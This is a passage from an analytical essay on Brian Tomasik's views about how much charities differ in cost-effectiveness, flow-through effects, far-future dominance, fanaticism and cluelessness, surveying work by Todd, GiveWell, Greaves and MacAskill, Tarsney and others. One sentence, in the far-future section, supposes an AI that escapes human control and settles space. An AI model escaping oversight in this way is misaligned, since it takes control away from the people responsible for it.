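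Some indirect effects, such as extra schooling, depend on how many children a charity's nets protect, while others, such as staff training, depend more on how much the charity spends. The ratio between two charities' total effects therefore depends on which kind is larger. Suppose one charity does 1,000 units of direct good per dollar and another does 1. If every unit of direct good leads to 2 more, and each charity also does 5 units of good per dollar simply by operating, the ratio of their totals is 3005/8, or about 376. If operating did 500 units of good per dollar instead, the ratio would be 3500/503, or about 7. Neither West nor Tomasik had figures that would settle which case is closer to the truth.

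### What uncertainty does to the ratio

Tomasik also argues from variance. If a charity's total effect is the sum of N independent effects, each with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of σ, then the total has a standard deviation of σ√N, or 5σ with 25 effects. Enormous ratios between charities arise when one charity's total is very close to zero, which becomes less likely as the number of effects grows.

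For example, suppose that charity Y's current estimate is 1,000 and charity X's is 1, and that further study will shift each estimate by a random amount with a standard deviation of 100. Y's estimate will probably stay between 800 and 1,200. X's has an even chance of ending up more than about 67 from zero, so the typical ratio of Y's estimate to X's, ignoring sign, falls from 1,000 to about 15. But X is almost as likely to turn out harmful as helpful, and its expected value is still 1.

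Tomasik concedes that a donor who must choose now should compare expected values and ignore the variance. If X had an expected value of exactly zero, the donor should prefer Y "to an infinite degree", even though further study would almost certainly move X away from zero. He also notes that the ratio between two charities with equal estimates can only grow. So the variance argument predicts what researchers will find later but gives no reason to change a donation today. His points about side effects and replaceability can change a donation because they are reasons to revise the estimates.

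A smaller difference in effectiveness between charities also matters when they compete for donors. Tomasik imagines a fundraiser who can raise either $500 from people who would otherwise give nothing or $600 from people who would otherwise support a less effective charity. If the fundraiser's charity is r times as effective as the other one, the second option has a net value of 600 − 600/r, which is more than 500 only if r is greater than 6. The fundraiser should therefore look for new donors if the factor is 5, but win over the other charity's donors if it is 10, which is still modest by Tomasik's standards.

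### Measured differences

Claims that charities differ enormously come largely from a 2013 paper by Ord, who used World Bank data on about 100 health interventions in developing countries. The best were around 10,000 times as cost-effective as the worst and about 50 times as cost-effective as the median. Todd looked for the same pattern in other datasets, comparing the top 2.5% of interventions in each with the median and the mean.

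| Data | Interventions | Top 2.5% against median | Top 2.5% against mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health in developing countries | 107 | 52 times | 11 times |
| Public health in the UK | about 200 | 120 times | 15 times |
| US social policies with positive results | about 300 | 68 times | 16 times |
| Education in low- and middle-income countries | 41 | 220 times | 20 times |
| Cutting greenhouse gases | about 20 | 18 times | 8 times |

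Todd prefers the comparison with the mean, which is what a donor who picked at random could expect. He also thinks the figures exaggerate the real differences, because errors probably inflated the estimates for the top interventions. In the health data, mosquito nets were estimated to save 90 years of healthy life per $1,000, whereas GiveWell's 2022 estimate works out at about 6. Todd guesses that the top 2.5% of measurable interventions in an area are 3 to 10 times better than the mean, and probably nearer 3. This is close to Tomasik's factor of 5, though Todd reaches it mainly by correcting errors in the estimates of direct effects. 80,000 Hours disagrees with Tomasik more clearly about differences between problem areas, which Todd thinks are often a hundredfold or a thousandfold.

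Michael Dickens tested the shape of the distribution in *Charity Cost-Effectiveness Really Does Follow a Power Law*, using 93 health interventions from a later edition of the same data. Under a power law, the chance that an intervention exceeds some level x is proportional to 1/x^α, so a smaller α means more extreme values. Dickens estimated α at 1.11, which means that about 8% of the interventions above a given level are also above ten times that level. But a log-normal distribution, which has fewer extreme values, fitted the data just as well. Errors in the estimates can also make extremes look more common than they are. In Dickens's simulations, typical errors of 50% implied a true α of about 1.15, and errors of 100% implied about 1.8. An α of 1.8 would reduce the 8% to under 2%.

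Caviola, Schubert and colleagues (2020), in *Donors vastly underestimate differences in charities’ effectiveness*, asked people how many times more effective the most effective charities for the global poor are than the average one. The median answer was between 1.5 and 2 among 168 Americans recruited online, depending on the wording, and 2 among 200 people recruited on the University of Oxford campus. It was 50 among 861 effective altruists and 100 among 45 experts on global poverty. The researchers treat the experts' median as the best available estimate. However, the middle half of the experts' answers ranged from 14 to 200, and the researchers didn't specify in the question whether "average" meant the mean or the median.

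None of this evidence can refute Tomasik, because it leaves out most indirect effects. Caviola and colleagues defined effectiveness as lives saved, and Dickens used years of healthy life. Most of Todd's data covers a single outcome, such as health, schooling or emissions. The US policy figures include several kinds of benefit, but not effects on the distant future. Those figures do support Tomasik's warning that attempts to help can do harm, since 19% of the policies made people worse off.

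A better test would measure indirect effects and see whether the gap narrows. GiveWell's *Re-evaluating the Impact of Unconditional Cash Transfers* (2024) measures them for one programme, in which the charity GiveDirectly gives about $1,000 to poor households in five African countries. Much of the new evidence comes from a trial that gave cash to 10,500 households in western Kenya. Each dollar generated about $2.50 of local economic activity, much of it among people who had received nothing. Four earlier studies had found no such spillovers or slightly negative ones, so GiveWell cautiously valued spillovers at 60 to 70% of the recipients' own gains in consumption. Counting spillovers alone raised the programme's estimated value to between 1.8 and 2.0 times the earlier estimate, and other revisions raised it to between 2.6 and 3.8 times, depending on the country.

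According to GiveWell's *GiveDirectly’s Cash for Poverty Relief Program* (2024), cash is now 30 to 40% as cost-effective as GiveWell's marginal grants. By these figures, the grants are about three times as good as cash, down from about nine times on the old estimate. If the new estimate had only added spillovers, they would be about five times as good. When a reader asked whether health programmes might have similar spillovers that GiveWell doesn't count, a GiveWell employee replied that they are probably smaller, because cash reaches whole villages at once and starts a burst of spending. If so, indirect effects aren't proportional to direct ones, which favours Tomasik's view over Beckstead's in this case. But the reply was an intuition that GiveWell still meant to check, and spillovers to nearby villages are a small part of what Tomasik means by flow-through effects.

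### The forecast about AI safety

Tomasik illustrated replaceability with a forecast about research on controlling advanced artificial intelligence. In mid-2014 he guessed that this research received about $1 million a year. Each extra dollar seemed immensely valuable with so little funding, but he expected mainstream researchers and larger funders to take up the problem if it was real, making the early work a tiny part of the total. In late 2017 he judged that this had largely come true.

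The funding has since grown far beyond that. Coefficient Giving, the funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, reports in *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* that it committed $168 million to AI safety and related work in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. It also reports that it was on track to exceed $1 billion in 2026. Its 2025 figure alone is about 350 times Tomasik's estimate for the whole field in 2014.

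He was right about the money, but early donations may still have achieved a lot. Tomasik himself says that early supporters brought about much of the later attention, and that attracting big funders may have been the most important result of their work. Coefficient Giving, which grew out of GiveWell, came out of the movement that took up the problem early. It also argues that money received today is worth more than money received in two years, because organisations need time to hire and plan. A donor in 2014 who correctly predicted the later funding could have taken it as a reason to give elsewhere or to give at once.

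Eight years after writing the essay, Tomasik commented on a republished copy that he still thought it was basically correct. He wrote that his argument is more plausible the more one expects many parts of society to shape the future. He would expect somewhat larger differences between charities if a small group were going to have dramatically more influence than most of the world, donors could identify that group in advance, and it wasn't already extremely well known. The last condition matters because a famous group could probably get funding elsewhere.

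## Whether the far future outweighs suffering that can be prevented now

In the third essay, Tomasik compares two charities. The Humane Slaughter Association makes death less painful for millions of farmed animals. Tomasik's own Foundational Research Institute studies how altruists might reduce suffering in the distant future. A donor can point to the animals the Humane Slaughter Association has helped, but the institute produces mostly research, much of which looks like ordinary philosophy.

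By far-future work, Tomasik means making the future more humane without changing the probability that there is one. He excludes preventing human extinction, which many writers consider the main way to help the far future. Preventing extinction from asteroids or engineered diseases makes it more likely that people will settle space, and he fears this would multiply suffering astronomically. He treats the dangers of AI separately, because an AI that escaped human control would probably settle space too. He thinks it reasonably likely that work on those dangers reduces suffering.

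### The calculation

Suppose that the near-term charity helps 10⁹ animals, and that the future will hold 10³⁸ beings for 10¹⁰ years, or 10⁴⁸ years of life. A small multiplier, m, reduces this total to what a charity can expect to influence. Suppose too that the far-future charity does nothing for animals now but is 1% better at influencing the future. The expected values are then

near-term charity: 10⁹ + m × 10⁴⁸

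far-future charity: 1.01 × m × 10⁴⁸

The far-future charity is the better choice if 0.01 × m × 10⁴⁸ is more than 10⁹, which means m must exceed 10⁻³⁷. This assumes that helping one animal is equal to improving one year of life, but a thousandfold error in that assumption would only move the threshold to 10⁻³⁴ or 10⁻⁴⁰.

The multiplier m has to account for several doubts. There may be no far future, or few beings in it who can feel. People alive today may be unlikely to hold such a powerful position. Chance or evolutionary pressures may wipe out whatever they achieve, and future people may prevent most of the preventable suffering anyway. Even if none of this is true, donors may not know which changes would help. Defenders of far-future dominance, the claim that effects on the far future outweigh all near-term effects, must hold that these doubts together don't reduce m below 10⁻³⁷.

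The result depends on which charity has the 1% advantage. If the near-term charity is 1% better at influencing the future, it wins for every positive value of m. The size of the future makes a small difference in long-run influence decisive, but it doesn't show which charity has more influence. If m were 10⁻²⁰, the billion animals would determine which charity is better only if the charities' long-run effects matched to within one part in 10¹⁹. Yet a far-future charity with the 1% advantage would still be only about 1% better overall. Tomasik therefore rejects the idea that far-future charities are millions of times better than others.

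Tomasik still expects a charity that aims at the far future to influence it better than one that doesn't. It would be a surprising coincidence if the best way to relieve suffering today were also the best way to improve the next billion years. But there are many more near-term charities, so one of them may do better by accident. Most people don't find humane slaughter reform radical, and it may prepare them to care about other kinds of minds. Research could backfire if its discoveries mainly help the majority who want life to spread, though he hopes this is rare.

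The institute's research may also be less needed than it seems. Karnofsky uses the phrase "broad market efficiency" for the tendency of other people to take good opportunities first. In 2012 Tomasik thought hardly anyone had considered the suffering of digital minds, but then he found many papers on the subject. He concludes that most good ideas will reach altruists eventually and that the institute mainly helps by getting them there sooner. He makes an exception for subjects that require a moral commitment as well as curiosity, such as the suffering of wild animals and insects.

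### Whether sheer size should decide

Tomasik thinks if the calculation is wrong, the method is most likely at fault. Karnofsky had questioned this kind of reasoning a year earlier in GiveWell's *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking* (2014). In sequence thinking, a person makes a best guess at each step of a single model and accepts whatever follows. In cluster thinking, the person considers several perspectives, such as a detailed model, common sense and the record of similar plans, and limits how much any uncertain one can count. In Karnofsky's example, an uncertain argument that animal welfare is 100,000 times as promising as global poverty gets no more weight than an argument that it is 10 times as promising.

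A cluster thinker limits the weight of any one argument, so the prospect of 10³⁸ future beings doesn't settle the question by number alone. But this limit doesn't favour the near term either, and Tomasik gives some rough arguments for the far future that a cluster thinker could accept. For example, most people ignore the distant future, so there may be easy opportunities left. DiGiovanni doubts that cluster thinking helps much with unforeseen effects. He says people may be able to tell which of their models are least likely to have missed something and still not know how to compare two actions using the best of them.

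A related worry is fanaticism, which means letting a tiny probability of an enormous payoff decide a choice. Tomasik's own conclusions kept reversing when he reasoned this way, as they do in the seat-belt dialogue. Donors could adopt rules of thumb that stop remote possibilities from deciding their choices. They could also put off drastic action and build the knowledge to study such questions properly. Tomasik mainly favours building knowledge, with the rules of thumb as a safeguard. This answer is convenient for the Foundational Research Institute, which exists to study such questions.

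Refusing all fanatical gambles has a drawback. In *The case for strong longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill compare saving a thousand lives for certain with a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a quintillion. The gamble saves a million lives in expectation, but it seems permissible to save the thousand. They also describe an argument by Beckstead and the philosopher Teruji Thomas, who imagine a long series of gambles, each slightly less likely to succeed than the last but with a far bigger prize. Anyone who accepts every step ends up taking the fanatical gamble, so avoiding it means refusing, at some point, an arbitrarily larger prize because its probability is slightly lower. Greaves and MacAskill tentatively accept the gambles, but they call fanaticism one of the most plausible ways their case could fail.

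### The anthropic penalty

Tomasik thinks the best objection that still uses expected values is an anthropic penalty, which lowers the probability that one holds an unusually powerful position. If a world contains N people, very few of them can control what happens to all the rest. The chance that any given person can help N people may therefore be about k/N, where k is a constant. The expected number helped is then N × k/N = k, however large N is.

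Tomasik's *How the Simulation Argument Dampens Future Fanaticism* (2016) argues that advanced civilisations might run many computer simulations of life on Earth, most of them short because long ones need more computing power. In that case, most copies of a present-day donor live in worlds with no distant future. Every copy can help those nearby, but only the few copies outside the simulations can influence the far future.

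A simplified version of the calculation shows what this does to the numbers. Let N be the amount of experience in the far future and E the amount on Earth now. Let f be the share of N that consists of simulated people who think they live on present-day Earth, and let D be a discount for the difficulty of influencing distant events. If fN is much larger than E, a donor's chance of being outside a simulation is about E/(fN). Far-future work then has an expected value of

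N × D × E/(fN) = DE/f

compared with E for near-term help. The size of the future has cancelled out, and far-future work wins only if D is greater than f. Tomasik's own rough estimate still put far-future work several orders of magnitude ahead, a much smaller lead than the size of the future would suggest.

The penalty stops the far future from outweighing present suffering only for someone who is almost certain that it applies in full. Tomasik estimates that the probability of it not applying would have to be below about 10⁻³⁰, and it is hard to be that sure of anything. He admits that this reply itself relies on a small probability, and that expected-value calculations may stop being useful at this point.

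Baumann takes the penalty more seriously in his 2017 supplement to the essay. He thinks it could cancel out the astronomical numbers before one looks at the evidence, but that our best models of the world are strong evidence that the stakes are astronomical. He estimates that 92% of all expected suffering lies more than 1,000 years ahead. He also estimates that far-future effects account for 90% of the variation in how typical altruistic projects affect expected suffering. He considers the second figure more relevant to decisions because suffering that nobody can influence shouldn't affect what people do.

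By Baumann's figures, the far future matters about ten times as much as the near term. The two figures are close because he doubts that near-term suffering is much easier to reduce. Wild animals and insects may account for most of it, the effects of helping them are hard to predict, and few people work on it. He offers the figures as personal estimates, without a calculation. The penalty would have to cancel nearly all of the difference in size to get from Tomasik's 10⁴⁸ years of life to Baumann's figures.

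### Splitting the donation

Tomasik still leans towards far-future work, but he feels he needs to give at least about 40% of his resources to near-term work. The thought of people and animals in extreme agony haunts him, and he feels it would be wrong to do nothing for those he can clearly help.

Someone who only wants to do the most good usually has no reason to split a donation. If the first $1,000 does more good at one charity than at another, the next $1,000 probably does too, unless the gift is large enough to use up the best opportunities. Tomasik used to criticize splitting donations for this reason. He now replies that he has two utility functions, or separate measures of what he wants. One measures the expected effects on the far future, and the other measures the prevention of torture-level suffering soon.

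Splitting donations between two utility functions makes sense if each function has its own claim on part of the budget, or if each extra dollar adds less to a function's value than the one before. Otherwise, if Tomasik gave each function a fixed weight and added the results, one charity would score higher per dollar and should get everything. He seems to have separate claims in mind, since he compares the parts of his brain to an electorate, but he doesn't explain in the essay why the near-term share should be 40% rather than 10% or 80%.

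Tomasik also defends the compromise by arguing that unease about a strange gamble may be a sign that the reasoning is wrong, and that competition from near-term charities may stop far-future researchers from drifting into enjoyable theorising. If he is right, these are reasons to think that near-term work does more good than the calculation suggests, and they should change the estimate for the whole donation. He also fears that if he suppressed his compassion, he might slide into a moral view that gives little weight to suffering.

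The compromise mostly sets the far-future argument aside without answering it, as Tomasik admits. He thinks it is often better to change one's values than to distort one's beliefs, and he suspects that many people reject far-future work on factual grounds because they want to help now. Readers who share his feeling may find this a good reason to split their donations, but it gives other readers no reason to do so.

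### Strong longtermism and the epistemic challenge

Greaves and MacAskill defend what they call strong longtermism, a view close to far-future dominance. They claim that in the most important decisions people face today, every option that is near-best overall is also near-best for the far future, and does much more good there than in the near future. Their near-term benchmark is mosquito nets, which save about 0.025 lives per $100. They estimate the benefit, in lives or their equivalent, of spending $100 on each of three kinds of far-future work, under three estimates of how many beings the future will contain.

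| Work | 10²⁴ future beings | 10¹⁸ future beings | 10¹⁴ future beings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting the remaining large asteroids | 300,000 | 0.3 | 0.00003 |
| Preparing for pandemics | 200 million | 200 | 0.02 |
| Making advanced AI safer | 1 trillion | 1 million | 100 |

Only AI safety does more good than the nets on all three estimates of the number of future beings, but it has the weakest evidence. Greaves and MacAskill judge that $1 billion of careful spending would lower the risk of an AI catastrophe by at least 0.001 percentage points, but say there is no hard quantitative evidence on this. Asteroid detection has the best-supported figures, but it does far less good than the nets if there will be 10¹⁴ future beings.

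Tomasik wouldn't count the first two rows as clear benefits, because they come from preventing extinction. Kruus finds in *Axiological Cluelessness* that if people are deeply ignorant about whether the long-term future is good or bad overall, reducing the risk of extinction is less cost-effective than some global health charities. This objection applies less to the AI row. Greaves and MacAskill point out that AI could shape a large civilisation that would exist either way, and improving such a civilisation is what Tomasik means by far-future work. Their table leaves out the long-run effects of the nets. They acknowledge that nets could be the best way to help the far future, but think this unlikely.

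*The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, by Tarsney, examines whether people can predict their effects on the far future well enough for those effects to matter when choosing causes. Tarsney considers attempts to move the world into a lasting better state when it would otherwise have stayed in a worse one. Forecasts of politics and technology get less accurate over longer periods, and there are few examples of anyone correctly predicting the effects of their actions even centuries ahead.

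Suppose, for example, that each year there is a 0.1% chance that some later event wipes out what a donor has achieved. The chance that the achievement survives falls below the threshold of 10⁻³⁷ after about 85,000 years, which is very early in a future of 10¹⁰ years. But the donor can't be sure the yearly risk is 0.1%. If there is a one-in-a-million chance that the achievement is permanent, its chance of surviving never falls below that, and the far future again outweighs suffering that can be prevented now.

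Tarsney's models show the same pattern. In one, humanity spreads through space and the value at stake grows with the cube of time. In the other, humanity stays on Earth at a steady size. Once he allows for uncertainty about the models and their numbers, the case for longtermism holds up well for anyone willing to maximise expected value. On some plausible views of the world, though, it depends entirely on minuscule probabilities of astronomical payoffs. He also assumes that people can assign precise probabilities, so his result doesn't address cluelessness.

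### Whether a guess can be better than chance

Tomasik argues that donors need very little insight for work on the far future to outweigh preventing suffering now. A guess about which action helps could be right 50.0000000001% of the time and wrong 49.9999999999% of the time, a difference of two in a trillion. With 10⁴⁸ years of life at stake, the expected gain would be 2 × 10³⁶. If the chance of affecting the future at all were only one in 10²⁷, the expected gain would still be 2 × 10⁹, twice the benefit of helping a billion animals.

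This is hard to reconcile with the first essay, where Tomasik dismissed most concrete gambles on the far future because they seemed about as likely to do harm as good. If an advantage of two in a trillion is enough, roughly even odds aren't a reason to ignore a gamble, but the donor has to know whether the tiny advantage favors good or harm.

If donors are clueless, they don't even know that. As in DiGiovanni's model of probability ranges, if a donor can only place the chance of being right somewhere between 49% and 51%, a hint worth two in a trillion can't settle the matter. Greaves and MacAskill think it would be too pessimistic to say that careful work on AI safety is no more likely to succeed than to backfire. In *Bracketing Cluelessness* (2025), Kollin, Clifton and colleagues think Greaves and MacAskill underestimate our ignorance. Reducing nuclear arsenals could weaken deterrence, for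 example, and research meant to prevent pandemics could help someone make a biological weapon. These examples don't show how often well-intended work backfires.

Kollin and colleagues propose bracketing, or setting aside, the effects that a donor is clueless about. In their example, a donor can save a child from malaria, which is worth 10 units, or grant a sick child's wish, which is worth 1. Either gift might also affect future generations, who lose 100 units if resources run out and gain 50 if they don't. If the donor grants the wish, the chance of running out is 30%, so the gift's total expected value is 1 − 30 + 35 = 6. If the donor saves the life, the evidence allows any chance from 30% to 80%, so the total is anywhere from −60 to 15. Because 6 falls within that range, neither gift is better overall. If the donor brackets the effects on future generations, saving the life is better,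 because it is worth 10 units and the wish is worth 1.

Kollin and colleagues conclude that bracketing generally favours near-term help, because people are usually more clueless about the distant future. They admit that bracketing can rank options in a circle, with A better than B, B better than C, and C better than A. To stop anyone from exploiting this, they add a rule for planning a series of choices. They also admit that bracketing may not always recommend gathering information that would make a donor less clueless, which could be a serious gap when one of the charities exists to gather such information.

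What to bracket can also be unclear. Eating less meat spares farmed animals but may mean more wild animals, and so more suffering. Clifton points out that a donor who is clueless about the combined effect could bracket the wild animals and support the change, or bracket the farmed animals and oppose it. Tomasik was similarly unsure whether vegetarianism reduced animal suffering overall, so he turned to humane slaughter, because making slaughter less painful needn't change how many animals there are.

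Because of this problem, DiGiovanni applies bracketing to moral outlooks in *Resolving radical cluelessness with metanormative bracketing* (2025). Someone may give weight to several outlooks, each combining a moral theory with standards for forming beliefs and making decisions. DiGiovanni would set aside the outlooks that give no verdict and follow the combined verdict of the rest. This rules out kicking a puppy, even for someone who can't tell how the kick would affect the far future. He thinks it plausibly favours near-term help too. But a person may also give some weight to an outlook that assigns precise probabilities to far-future effects, and its enormous stakes could outweigh everything else. DiGiovanni replies that the stakes of different outlooks aren't automatically comparable, and that he finds the reasons for near-term help stronger. He grants that favouring the far future isn't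 obviously unreasonable.

Vinding isn't convinced that people are clueless about the long term, but he asks what would follow if they were. Suppose someone has 95% confidence that all consequences count and 5% confidence that only the consequences people can realistically assess count. If the first view doesn't favor any action, the person can follow the second. This needn't mean helping only those alive now. In one of Vinding's illustrations, 99% of the value that people can influence lies within the next 700 years, and in another, which allows for expansion into space, nearly all of it lies within 10,000 years. But if Tomasik is right that donors can do even slightly better than chance, the first view does favor some actions, and this approach no longer works because far more is at stake under that view.

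Vinding's *A virtue-based approach to reducing suffering given long-term cluelessness* also offers a reason to help that doesn't depend on total consequences. He imagines a general who can stop soldiers from torturing people but can't predict the long-term results. A compassionate person would stop the torture anyway. Such a person would also save 1,000 chickens from being boiled alive before saving 10, so this approach can still favour effective charities. It supports Tomasik's near-term giving better than his two utility functions do, because it treats compassion as a reason that applies to other people too. It doesn't settle how much of a donation should be guided by compassion.
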